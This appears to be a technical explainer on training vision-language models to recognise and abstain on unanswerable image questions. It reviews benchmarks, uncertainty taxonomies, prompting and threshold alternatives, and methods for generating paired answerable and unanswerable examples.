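# Teaching vision-language models to say when they do not know, using synthetic training data

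## What it means for a vision-language model to abstain, and why it rarely does

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Chatbots that accept photographs, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, run on VLMs. A standard task for VLMs is visual question answering, in which the model answers a question about a picture. Developers first train a VLM on a very large amount of text and images, then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. For visual question answering, each example consists of an image, a question and the response the model should give.

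A question about an image is unanswerable when the image does not contain enough evidence to settle it. For example, a photograph of an opaque medicine bottle with its label facing the camera can show how many tablets to take a day, but not how many are left. If the bottle is turned so that the label is hidden, the dosage question becomes unanswerable too. The useful response is to point out what is missing, but a VLM will often give a number instead. For a common medicine, the dose it gives may well be correct, which makes the failure hard to notice.

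Abstention means withholding an answer and saying that the question cannot be answered or that the model does not know. Abstaining on a question that the image does answer is false abstention, and any method that reduces guessing risks increasing it. Abstention is spontaneous when the prompt neither mentions it nor offers it as an option. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, put 150 unanswerable questions about ordinary photographs to a range of models. Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on 22.5% of them when given only the question, but classed 96.7% as unanswerable when asked to judge, yes or no, whether the image was sufficient. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 22.0% and 86.0%.

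Another photograph would remove the uncertainty about the hidden label, which is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge or information. No photograph would help predict whether the patient will remember tonight's dose, because that uncertainty is aleatoric and comes from unpredictability in the event itself.

### Low confidence, missing evidence and stated confidence

"Knowing when it doesn't know" covers at least three abilities, and a model can have one of them without the others.

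In selective prediction, a program computes a score for how likely the model's answer is to be right and withholds the answer when the score falls below a cutoff. Moving the cutoff trades coverage (the share of questions that get an answer) against risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). The procedure does not check whether the image contains the evidence needed to answer the question.

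Recognising an unanswerable question is a judgement about the input. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) train models to decline when the image is blank or the wrong one. They say that the decision to decline should depend on whether the input supports the question, however likely a guess is to be right. On questions from ten domains, ranging from chest X-rays to scanned documents, at least one of the five hosted models they tried answered correctly without the image 46% of the time. A selective predictor would let through a confident guess of that kind. A model can also be likely to get an answerable question wrong. A sharp photograph of a crowd shows how many people are in it, but a model that counts badly should still abstain.

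A model can also state its confidence, in words ("probably") or as a number. It is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But a model can express doubt and still answer instead of abstaining. In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models explore photographed rooms step by step and then answer spatial questions. They allowed "cannot determine" as a reply. In 37.4% of its episodes, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that it had never seen an object and then answered a question about it. One such note read "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses".

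Synthetic training data is mostly meant to teach models to recognize when an image lacks the evidence to answer a question. This is because whoever builds an example can know whether the answer is in the image, since they put it in or took it out, but can't know in advance whether a particular model will get the question right.

### Why ordinary training favours answering

Vision-language models rarely abstain partly because of their training examples. Fine-tuning makes the target response more probable, given the image and the question. If every target is an answer, fine-tuning never makes a response like "the label is facing away" more probable. *Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2024) criticises the usual training method for this, and adds that most material on the internet describes what is definitely in a picture. Ahmed and colleagues make the stronger claim that training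 data contain no absent or mismatched images, so the loss (the quantity that training minimises) never measures the model's behaviour in those cases. They also show formally why the loss allows a model to ignore the image.

Some training sets probably do include examples that pair an inadequate image with a target of declining, but these are probably rare next to examples that pair an image with an answer. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, think it very likely that VLMs have met noisy and off-topic pictures in their vast training corpora. Some public datasets contain unanswerable questions, and the developers of the largest models do not publish their full training mixtures. He and Chen hypothesize that later training, which reinforces helpful and substantial responses, also makes models less likely to decline.

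Models also rarely abstain because of how they are graded. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student whose best guess has a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by leaving a blank. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so abstaining is never the best response. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric that may still score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. Developers select and tune models to do well on such tests, which the paper argues favors guessing.

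Their proposed repair is to print a confidence target *t* in the instructions and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and a 30% guess becomes a very bad idea.

A benchmark can give credit for correct abstention and still reward guessing, as the benchmark of Liu and colleagues does. Let *q* be the chance that a question is unanswerable, and *p* the chance that a guess is right if the question is answerable. Abstaining scores *q* on average, and guessing scores (1 − *q*)*p*. The published scores imply that just under 7% of the questions are unanswerable, and random guessing scores 28% on the answerable ones. A model with no other information therefore expects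 about 0.26 from guessing and 0.07 from abstaining. A long, fruitless search for the table should raise *q*, which weakens the case for guessing. Claude Opus 5.5 got the best overall score for independent exploration while correctly rejecting none of the unanswerable questions. This shows that guessing is a winning strategy on this benchmark, but not that the model guesses for that reason, since a habit left over from training would look the same.

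How often models abstain also depends on the setting. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models that use software tools to trace land changes in satellite images. When the evidence was insufficient, Claude Opus 5.5 said so in 35 of 36 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 36. But GPT-6 Astra gave the same reply in 38.8% of runs on a separate set of recognition questions, mostly without having looked at an image, and Opus 5.5 consistently got some of those questions right. A high abstention rate is therefore not evidence of good judgement by itself.

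### From blind photographers to generated examples

The survey *From Image to Language* (2023) traces research on unanswerable visual questions back to VizWiz, a mobile application that Jeffrey Bigham and colleagues introduced in 2010. Blind users could photograph something, ask about it and get a reply from a paid human worker. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) turned this material into a dataset of over 31,000 photos with spoken questions, each with ten crowdsourced answers. Blind users often miss the object or blur it because they cannot see the viewfinder, so many of the questions cannot be answered from the picture. The dataset therefore sets two tasks, predicting whether a question is answerable and answering it if so.

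*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) treats abstention as selective prediction, where the aim is for the model to abstain rather than answer incorrectly. It focuses more on unreliable models than on inadequate photographs. Chandu and colleagues object that such work deals with questions that have definite answers and does not address uncertainty in the input.

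UNK-VQA, which Guo, Jiao and colleagues released in 2023, contains roughly 10,000 questions taken from an existing collection of answerable ones, with a defect deliberately introduced into either the question or its image. *Dr. No* (2026), a study that uses the benchmark, reports that the alterations include swapped nouns, modified attributes and mismatched scenes. The multiple-choice version lists "Unanswerable" as an option, so it can't measure whether a model would abstain without being offered that choice.

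For *Certainly Uncertain*, released in 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Chandu and colleagues first wrote a taxonomy of uncertainty and then generated about 178,000 questions to fill its categories. VizWiz contains whatever problems the app's users happened to have, whereas a taxonomy lets the builder decide which problems to include and how often, and pair each with a matched answerable case. The drawback is that other models generate the examples, and their errors end up in the data.

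### Whether a prompt or a threshold would do

Adding a sentence to the prompt can sometimes get a model to abstain without fine-tuning, which takes effort and can damage other abilities. Wang and Nalisnick asked models to sort noisy photographs into ten categories and added a line allowing "unknown" for ambiguous images. Accuracy on the images the models still classified rose sharply, to near perfection in several settings. The same approach failed on galaxy images, where the models lacked the expertise to recognize ambiguity.

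Results are more mixed when the image looks fine but one needed piece of evidence is missing. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) showed models pairs of simulated physics videos. In each pair, one video hid or cut off the outcome or came with an unanswerable question. Telling the models to reply "I don't know" when evidence was insufficient raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains) from 30% to 83%, with false abstention at about 4%. GPT-5 Mini's recall rose only from 3% to 34%. Recall for Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, rose from 43% to 76%, but its false abstention rose from under 3% to over 25%.

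Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tried a much sterner instruction that spelled out consequences for wrong answers, and no single model they tested got past 76% recall. They conclude that models need training to abstain, but they infer this from the failure of the alternatives, since their experiments include no such training. The Gemini 3.1 Pro result suggests that a good prompt is a serious alternative to training for a strong model, so anyone who fine-tunes a model to abstain should compare it with the original model under such a prompt. However well it is worded, a prompt only helps if somebody thinks to include it, and a user who believes the label is in the picture has no reason to.

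Confidence thresholds are also hard to use. The model's internal probabilities are often unavailable for commercial systems. Madhusudhan and colleagues could use them with Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, but the best cutoff amounted to abstaining on every question. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate its own confidence from 1 to 5. The best cutoff was 1 on questions from science and engineering exams and 4 on questions about long documents. They found those cutoffs using the test answers, which are not available in deployment.

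Chandu and colleagues compared the two approaches on an older model, Qwen-VL-Chat. They measured F1 on unanswerable questions, which combines how many of them the model catches with how often its abstentions are correct. A threshold raised F1 from 66 to 73, and fine-tuning on their synthetic data raised it to 85. The test questions came from the same process as the training data, which favours fine-tuning, so the gap is likely to be smaller on questions from other sources.

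### The steps of the work

1. Choose the kinds of uncertainty that the model should recognise. Practice on hidden labels may do nothing for ambiguous questions.
2. Generate examples of each kind, preferably as contrastive pairs: two closely matched examples, one answerable and one not, that differ in one respect. The bottle facing the camera and the bottle facing the wall form such a pair.
3. Discard the invalid examples, such as an "unanswerable" question whose answer is still visible in a corner. Remove shortcuts as well, meaning cues in the question or the image alone that give away whether the question is answerable.
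4. Fix the scores before any training, since a model that declines everything has perfect abstention recall.
5. Fine-tune the model, usually with ordinary answerable questions in the mix so that it doesn't forget how to answer.
6. Check whether the model already separates answerable from unanswerable questions internally. He and Chen found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B does, and in such a case training can aim at getting the response to follow the internal signal.
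7. Test for transfer, the appearance of the trained behaviour on kinds of question, images or formats absent from the training data.
8. Run benchmarks that other people built, including ordinary ones with no unanswerable questions, where false abstention and lost accuracy will show up.

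## Deciding which kinds of uncertainty the training data should cover

Choosing the kinds of uncertainty comes before generating the data because the choice determines which examples the model trains on. Chandu and colleagues use five classes, three epistemic and two aleatoric. They wrote a separate prompt with worked examples for each class, so readers can check what the labels mean in practice.

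| Class | Why the model should abstain | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (epistemic) | The answer needs facts from outside the image | "How many calories in this meal?" |
| Complexity (epistemic) | The question is too hard or too tedious | "How many tree leaves are seen in the image?" |
| Extraneous (epistemic) | The image lacks something the answer needs | "What color is the car?", after an edit has removed the car |
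| Temporal (aleatoric) | The answer depends on events the image does not show | "Are the two people riding the horses going to fall?" |
| Ambiguity (aleatoric) | The question has more than one reading | "What is the giraffe doing?", when there are two giraffes |

Extraneous questions make up half of the 76,600 unanswerable questions in the training set, and the other four classes have roughly 9,500 each. Training on the whole set therefore gives a model about four times as many examples of missing objects as of ambiguous questions.

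### Problems with the five classes

Chandu and colleagues define the largest class, extraneous questions, in two incompatible ways. In their introduction, a question is extraneous when the image lacks context or details needed to answer it. In their taxonomy, "extraneous awareness" is the ability to identify and disregard things in the image that are irrelevant to the question. Both definitions remain in the version published in 2025. A builder following the introduction would turn the medicine bottle's label to the wall and train the model to abstain, while one following the taxonomy would put the bottle on a cluttered shelf with its label showing and train the model to answer. The dataset follows the introduction.

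Even in that sense, the class mixes missing evidence with false premises. When an editing program removes a car and fills the gap with plausible background, viewers can see that there is no car. A question about the car then has a false premise, but nothing about the picture is uncertain. The label facing the wall is a case of missing evidence, because it has a dose printed on it that the picture doesn't show. One of the generating prompts lists "Nothing" as a suitable reply to an unanswerable question about what is on a man's head, but that is the correct answer if the man is bareheaded.

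The complexity class has the opposite problem, because the evidence is available. Its prompt specifies questions that are too complex even for humans and excludes those that need additional information. Chandu and colleagues can still call the class epistemic because their definition includes uncertainty that a better model would remove. But a complex question may well have an answer. "Several thousand" is a fair answer to the question about leaves. Another example in the prompt asks how the people riding two elephants interact with their environment, and gives "Unanswerable" as the target. The caption describes them sitting in wooden seats, wearing helmets and crossing a jungle. That is enough for a decent answer, so training on this target teaches the model to abstain when it could answer.

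The boundary of the knowledge class depends on how much guessing the builder tolerates. The calorie question falls in this class, even though its caption lists everything on the tray and a dietitian could estimate a range. The same prompt treats the question of who is riding the elephants as answerable, although the target answer, "Most likely tourists", is also a guess.

The temporal class is supposed to be aleatoric, but its definition covers past events as well as future ones, and more information can often settle questions about the past. A race in a photograph may already have a winner, even if the photograph doesn't show who it was. One of the prompt's examples is "Is the clock still working?", asked about a clock on a shelf. A second photograph taken a minute later would answer the question, so the uncertainty is epistemic by Chandu and colleagues' definition.

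Ambiguity has the same difficulty, because the user can clarify which giraffe the question is about. The prompt for ambiguous questions also includes one that isn't ambiguous, which asks whether a bird's-eye view was taken from a tree, a mountain or a drone. The question is clear, but the photograph lacks the evidence to answer it. Of the four unanswerable examples in the two aleatoric prompts, only the one about riders who may fall is clearly aleatoric.

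### Whether the epistemic/aleatoric division holds up

Some of this is careless labelling, but the division itself is also disputed. Chandu and colleagues use a coin toss to illustrate aleatoric uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the same uncertainty would become epistemic for someone who knew the coin's full physical state, because they could predict the result better than chance. The distinction is clear only within a chosen model of the situation. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) also treats the boundary as a modelling choice. It adds a third kind, ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the analyst's variables and categories fit the problem. The question about the absent car comes close to this, since no information about colours would help.

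Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a poor fit for chatbots. They list seven schools of thought about what the two terms mean and show that some contradict each other even in toy cases. Suppose a learner has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities: it always lands heads or always lands tails. Epistemic uncertainty is then maximal if defined by how much the remaining candidates disagree, but close to zero if defined by how many remain. Estimates of the two kinds are also hard to tell apart in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which the two kinds of measures had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, meaning they ranked examples in almost the same order.

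Their point about conversation matters most for training data. The uncertainty in an underspecified question, such as the giraffe question, looks aleatoric when a program has to answer at once, because no amount of training would reveal what this user meant. If the program can ask a clarifying question, the same uncertainty becomes reducible, and therefore epistemic.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, turns the complaint into a proof. The standard measure splits the uncertainty about an answer *Y*, given training data *D*, by means of a hidden fact *J*:

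H(*Y* | *D*) = H(*Y* | *J*, *D*) + I(*J*; *Y* | *D*)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty, and I is mutual information, which measures how much someone would learn about *Y* from knowing *J*. H(*Y* | *J*, *D*) is the aleatoric part, because it remains even for someone who knows *J*. The mutual information is the epistemic part.

Suppose data can come from two places, A and B. At A, every label is a fair coin flip that has nothing to do with *J*. At B, the label is *J* itself, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training data come from A, and the question is about B. The total uncertainty is one bit, and knowing *J* would remove all of it, so the measure counts the whole bit as epistemic. Under the usual definition, though, uncertainty is epistemic if more training data would remove it. A single observation at B would remove all of this uncertainty, but no amount of data from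 A removes any of it, so the measure and the definition cannot both be right.

Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how one gets more information. Some epistemic uncertainty goes away with more of the same data, and some only with data from a different source. Young rejects the possible defence that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data. Young argues that this gives up the definition as people use it, because systems that collect more samples for uncertain cases usually draw them from the same source as before. The medicine bottle is much like the construction, since one photograph of its front reveals the dose, which a thousand more of its back would not.

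Some recent papers still defend the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating both kinds together in classification, makes the terms workable by defining them for a fixed input. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain for someone who knew the true probability of every answer given that input, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports estimating the two separately on text. The epistemic estimate followed the model's confusion, and the aleatoric estimate followed disagreement among human annotators, though only on datasets that had recorded that disagreement. The difference between the estimates helped decide which of the model's intermediate labels to correct and how to route examples in sentiment and toxicity tasks.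 Even Kirchhof and colleagues grant that such numbers have been useful in structured tasks like classification.

So the split can probably be made to work when the input is fixed and the possible answers are listed in advance, but it may not suit training data for a VLM, whose user can send another photograph. If the input is a photograph of the back of the bottle, even perfect knowledge of the probabilities leaves the dose uncertain. That uncertainty is aleatoric under the definitions in *JUCAL*, but Chandu and colleagues would call it epistemic. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses the words in yet another way. It has a judge model label a wrong answer "epistemic" if the reasoning sounded confident and "aleatoric" if it hedged. Anyone who merges labelled examples from several projects should expect the two labels to have inconsistent meanings.

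It is more practical to label each question by what would settle it, which is close to Young's conclusion. Another photograph would settle the questions about the dose and the clock, and the recipe and the weights would settle the one about calories. The user can say which giraffe they mean, and only waiting will show whether the riders fall. A builder can write these labels without taking a side in the dispute, and can use them as a guide to what the model should say.

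### The right response depends on the kind

When evidence is missing, the model should abstain and say what is missing and, preferably, what would help ("the label is facing away; could you turn the bottle?"). When the question assumes something false, the model should correct the assumption. "There is no car in this picture" is more useful than "I don't know", which suggests that a car might be there.

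A model should respond to an ambiguous question by asking for clarification or listing the possible interpretations. The target for the giraffe example is "There are multiple giraffes. Unanswerable". But according to the caption, the giraffe on the left is eating leaves and the one on the right is standing by a tree trunk, so the model could answer for both in one sentence. Listing works when there are few interpretations and the image shows the answer to each. If there are forty people in the picture and the question is "What is she holding?", the model should ask who "she" is.

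Chandu and colleagues accept this reasoning when they test on other people's data. They left out the ambiguous category of UNK-VQA, a benchmark of deliberately flawed questions and images, because its questions had several plausible answers and listing them all should count as correct. Yet they train models to abstain on the questions in their own ambiguity class. The models they tested did worse on this class than on the other aleatoric class, perhaps partly because the answer key marks some sensible replies wrong.

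A model should respond to a question about an unpredictable event with a hedged estimate. The riders in the temporal example are performing dressage, and their horses are rearing as part of the routine, so "probably not" gives the user more information than a refusal. A calorie range is also useful, even if nobody can give the exact figure. Chandu and colleagues acknowledge that a best guess can be more suitable than either answering or abstaining, but leave such answers to future work.

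Existing graders do little to distinguish kinds of uncertainty. Chandu and colleagues instruct their judge model to treat "I am not sure, but I think the answer is blue" as an answer, which is a failure on an unanswerable question. A reply that says the colour is impossible to tell and then lists common car colours counts as a refusal, so the order of the hedge and the guess can decide the score. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) also counts hedged answers as attempts to answer. It separates refusals by reason (missing evidence, safety, or no clear reason), but its evidence category covers insufficient evidence, false premises, ambiguous references and judgements that no image could support. A model that gave the same stock refusal in all four situations, citing a lack of visual evidence, would score perfectly.

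A builder who wants a different response for each kind of uncertainty therefore has to write separate target responses and find or build a grader that accepts them. If the project can support only one kind of response, leaving out ambiguous questions and questions that ask for predictions is safer than training the model to refuse them, because refusing a question like the giraffe one is effectively false abstention.

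### What other schemes include and omit

MoHoBench, which Suresh and colleagues used in their experiments, sorts unanswerable questions by what is wrong with the question. MM-UPD, a multiple-choice benchmark by Miyai and colleagues, sorts them by which parts of the input don't match. UNK-VQA sorts them by the edit that made them unanswerable. VAD-R, which He and Chen built from unedited photographs, labels them by why the picture is not enough to answer the question, and a question can have several such reasons.

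| Scheme | Kinds it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chandu and colleagues | Outside knowledge, complexity, missing object, events over time, ambiguity | Blur, cropping and low resolution; matters of opinion |
| MM-UPD | Correct option missing; options that do not fit the question; image that does not fit the question | Relevant images with one detail missing; ambiguity; future events |
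| UNK-VQA | Misleading image context; masked object; copied or moved object; over-specified question; question with details missing | Outside knowledge; complexity; future events |
| MoHoBench | Context-dependent, false-premise, subjective or philosophical, and vague questions | Separate classes for defects of the photograph |
| VAD-R | Too small or low resolution; occluded; out of frame; unreadable text; object not present; outside information | Ambiguity; future events; matters of opinion |

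Two of MM-UPD's three kinds of unsolvable problem exist only in multiple-choice tests, so they are of little use for a model that answers in free text. A user who asks about a medicine bottle doesn't supply answer options. The third kind, an image unrelated to the question, is an easy case compared with a photograph that shows the right object from the wrong side.

UNK-VQA includes subtler defects, but unevenly. In the copy that He and Chen analysed, 2,519 of the 5,991 unanswerable questions came from over-specifying the question and only 945 from masking or copying an object. Labels based on edits are also limited because they record what the builder did rather than what the model should say. A masked object may look occluded or absent, and the two cases need different replies.

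VAD-R is the most useful of the five for photographs that people take themselves. A model can turn labels such as "out of frame" and "too small" directly into an explanation and a request for a better picture. VAD-R also separates absent objects from hidden ones, which Chandu and colleagues' extraneous class does not. Only 9.5% of its unanswerable questions involve absent objects, while 52.4% involve detail that is too small or coarse and 44.3% involve occlusion. Chandu and colleagues' largest class, by contrast, consists of cases where an object has been removed from the scene.

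The VAD-R proportions don't measure how often each problem occurs in use, because a model wrote the questions and filters then removed most of them. Questions that need outside information make up 1.7% of the set (16 of 926), and a museum app would surely get more. The best way to estimate the real frequencies is to collect a sample of questions from the intended users and sort them by hand. For similar applications, VizWiz can serve as that sample, since its questions came from blind people using a phone.

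No single scheme covers everything in the table. A general assistant probably needs VAD-R's reasons for defects of the photograph, MoHoBench's false premises and subjective questions, and Chandu and colleagues' ambiguous and temporal questions. The ambiguous and temporal questions should probably be rewritten so that the target is a clarification or an estimate. Chandu and colleagues' complexity class is the easiest to drop, because its questions are rare in practice and the model should try to answer many of them.

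### Questions that the image answers and the model gets wrong

All five schemes classify questions by what the photograph shows or how the question is worded, so the label would be the same for any model. None has a class for questions where the photograph contains the answer but the model misreads it. Chandu and colleagues' general definition of epistemic uncertainty mentions the model's own limited understanding, but none of their classes covers it. Their complexity class comes closest, but its prompt asks for questions that are too hard for people as well.

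Misreading is a common way for VLMs to fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The picture plainly shows four, but models from more than one company got it wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. The benchmark selects for failure, because at least one of five leading models had to get each starting question wrong. The 73% therefore describes what remains hard, and the top five models still answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

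*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a similar result on a test of intuitive visual reasoning. Of 8,573 failures by 24 models, 53% were errors in perception and 41% were errors in inferring something that the image only implies. The two most common specific causes were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, person or role (20%).

Training on unanswerable inputs doesn't directly reduce these errors, and it could make them worse. In a contrastive pair, the target for the answerable half is always an answer. If the model can't count the mugs, fine-tuning still trains it to give a number, because the builder looked at the picture and labelled the question answerable. A model could learn to abstain on every hidden label and answer every question that can be answered from the image, and still miscount the mugs without expressing any doubt.

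Covering the model's own ignorance requires a different kind of label, based on which questions that particular model gets wrong. These labels go out of date when the model improves, whereas text that faces a wall in an image is unreadable to every model. The labels also take more work to produce, because someone has to run the model and check its answers. Asking the model where it is weak would be more convenient.

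In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested whether 27 open and 6 proprietary models could predict which types of visual task they would do worse on. Before testing a model on a task type, they described it to the model, showed it two example questions and asked what percentage of such questions it would get right. They then took pairs of task types and checked whether the model had predicted lower accuracy on the one it did worse on. The open models did so for 52% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. GLM-4.6V-Flash, a typical open model, predicted 80% on spatial relations and scored 88%, but predicted 82% on visual mathematics and scored 52%. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted its average accuracy almost exactly (86% against 87%), but it predicted its lowest score on finding details in high-resolution images, which was one of its best tasks,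 at 94%.

The models were no better at judging how the image would affect their accuracy. Every open model underestimated how much its accuracy would drop as the number of objects to count increased, and 22 of the 27 predicted about the same accuracy with 21 to 50 objects as with one to three. This overconfidence is a problem because crowded scenes are where a model should be most ready to indicate that its count may be wrong.

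Kim and Moon also trained models to predict their own accuracy. The models learned roughly how good they were overall, and that estimate carried over to task types left out of training, but they did not learn which of those types were hard for them. They picked the harder of two unseen types in 48% to 68% of cases, and models trained on a different model's accuracy did just as well.

Two signals that take less work to obtain did help. The average accuracy of other models identified the harder task type in 94% of cases, since what is hard for one VLM is mostly hard for all of them. A builder can therefore find many of a model's likely weak spots in published benchmark results without testing that model. The other signal is the probability that a model assigns to its own answers. Averaged over just five unlabelled questions of a type, it partly tracked weaknesses particular to that model, with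 a correlation of 0.26 after Kim and Moon removed the difficulty that all models share. The models' advance predictions reached only 0.12, which is not clearly different from zero, and the confidence they stated right after answering also revealed little about these weaknesses. A correlation of 0.26 is too weak to label individual questions, but it could help decide which task types to check by hand.

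## Generating paired answerable and unanswerable examples

Each kind of uncertainty that a dataset builder chooses to cover needs many examples, and each unanswerable example should have an answerable partner. Builders can make these pairs in four main ways: editing a photograph, writing two questions about one photograph, damaging the evidence in an existing test question, or rendering a simulated room from different positions. The methods differ most in how the builder knows that the unanswerable example really is unanswerable.

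### An early dataset without pairs

In *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation*, Cha, Lee and colleagues (2024) built IDK-Instructions, an early training set for this purpose, from doubts that people had already expressed. They started with VQAv2, a large collection of questions about photographs in which each question has about ten human answers. They kept every question with at least one answer containing a phrase such as "don't know", "not sure", "unknown" or "none", which left 13,807 questions for training and 6,624 for validation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote the target replies from the questions and human answers, without seeing the photographs.

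The method saves work by reusing questions that people have already written and judged, but its filter is too loose. One worked example in the prompt is "Is the bird female?" Six people had answered yes, two no, one "maybe" and one "I don't know", and the target reply is that the bird's sex is unknown. The word "none" accounts for just over half of the keyword matches, but it is often the right answer. One of the dataset's four categories covers questions that a human may not be able to answer but a robot might, such as which city a photograph shows. A model trained on these questions learns to express doubt even if it recognises the city.

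After training on a mixture that included these replies, the small open model LLaVA-1.5 expressed doubt on 83.7% of the validation questions, up from 3.7%, but its accuracy on VQAv2 itself fell from 75% to 69.5%. Cha and colleagues detected doubt by searching for listed words such as "sorry" and "none", so the 83.7% is probably somewhat too high. The bigger problem is that the questions have no matched answerable versions, so a model can do well without checking the picture by learning which questions tend to be answered with doubt, such as those about someone's age.

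### Removing the object from the photograph

Chandu and colleagues make their pairs for the extraneous class by taking a photograph from VQAv2, with an existing question and answer, and deleting whatever the question is about. For example, if the photograph shows a red car parked outside a bakery and the question is "What is the color of the car?", with the answer "red", deleting the car makes the question unanswerable.

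1. **Find the object.** GPT-4 receives the question and answer, but not the photograph, and names the object whose removal would make the question unanswerable. Here that is "red car". For some questions no removal would work, and GPT-4 should then return "na". Whether a picture shows day or night depends on the whole scene, for example, and a viewer can infer that a woman is standing on the floor even after an edit.
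2. **Mask it.** Grounded-SAM, which combines a detector that accepts text queries with a model that traces outlines, searches the photograph for "red car" and marks its pixels. The pipeline widens this mask by about ten pixels on each side, so that no rim of red paint survives.
3. **Fill the hole.** LaMa, an inpainting model, replaces the masked pixels with plausible surroundings. The photograph now shows an empty kerb in front of the bakery.
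4. **Write the question.** GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, receives both photographs and writes a question that only the original answers, along with a reply for each. For the car, the question could be "What color is the car?", with "Red" for the original and "I don't see a car" for the edited copy.

The output is two training examples with the same question and different images. The prompt in the last step rules out yes/no questions and favours questions about an object's properties over questions about its presence, because "Is there a car?" can still be answered after the edit.

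Writing a new question is useful even though VQAv2 already supplies one, because GPT-4V can base the question on what the edit actually changed, whereas GPT-4 chose the object without access to the image. If Grounded-SAM masks a bicycle by mistake, GPT-4V can still write a valid question about the bicycle.

Chandu and colleagues acknowledge that an error by any model in the chain can leave a supposedly unanswerable question answerable, but they checked only the test questions by hand. For example, Grounded-SAM may miss part of the car, or LaMa may leave a smear that is still recognisably red. The question may also remain answerable because a second car is parked further down the street or the bakery window reflects the first one.

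To stop models from treating traces of editing as a cue to abstain, they also tried removing an unrelated object, such as the bakery's sign, while leaving the question answerable. The results hardly changed, so they left these examples out, and the target response for every edited image in the training set is to abstain.

A simpler version of the pipeline uses GQA, a dataset whose photographs come with scene graphs, which are lists of the objects in a picture with their properties and relations. The scene graph already identifies the object that each question is about. The program removes that object and every other object with the same label, which deals with the second car as long as the annotators recorded it. It keeps the original question and picks the new reply at random from four templates:

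- "I don't know."
- "I don't see any [object]."
- "There is no [object] in the image."
- "I can't see any [object]."

The GQA version needs no GPT-4 calls, while each VQAv2 pair needs two, plus masking and inpainting. It produced about 53,000 training questions, compared with 24,000 from VQAv2. If half of the GQA questions are unanswerable, the four templates supply about a third of all abstention targets in the training set. Because the templates are chosen at random, about a quarter of these examples teach the model to say only that it doesn't know, when it should point out that the object is absent.

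### Writing two questions from a caption

The other four classes (knowledge, complexity, temporal and ambiguity) need no image editing. Their photographs come from DOCCI, a collection of about 15,000 images with long, detailed descriptions written by people. GPT-4 receives one description, a definition of the class and two worked examples, but not the photograph. It then writes an unanswerable question and an answerable question about the same photograph, with a reply to each.

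The knowledge prompt uses the example of a tray of buttered bread with almonds, fruit, a meatball with broccoli and a cookie. It pairs the calorie question with an answerable one, "Which cuisine is the meal?", whose answer is "English meal". GPT-4 can also write "Not a good question" if it can only generate questions that outside knowledge would not help answer, such as what two people in the picture are talking about.

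This method takes the least work for a builder who already has good captions, since one call produces a complete pair. It is also the only one of the four that readily produces questions about the future or about facts from outside the picture.

The main weakness of using GPT-4 to judge whether a question is answerable is that it works from a description of the photograph, while the trained model sees the photograph itself. If a description mentions a bus but not the route number on its front, GPT-4 may treat the number as unknowable even though it is legible in the photograph. Longer descriptions make this error less likely but can't rule it out. The temporal prompt defines an unanswerable question as one whose answer cannot be inferred from the caption, so a question can meet that definition even when the photograph shows the answer.

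The worked examples also contain mistakes, and GPT-4 receives them with every request. In the ambiguity prompt, a description of two giraffes in a zoo is paired with the answerable question "Where are the people sitting?" and the answer that they are on elephants' backs. The description mentions no people or elephants, so the answer seems to belong to another example. In the temporal prompt, the answerable question about two horses performing dressage is "Has the race started?", and the answer is "Yes", although there is no race. "English meal" is doubtful too. Mistakes in the answerable half matter as much as those in the unanswerable half, because they train the model to answer questions when the picture gives no basis for an answer.

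The prompts for knowledge and temporal questions specify that the answerable and unanswerable questions should be as similar as possible. But the prompts for complexity and ambiguity specify a convoluted answerable question, so wording alone may be enough to tell the two questions apart.

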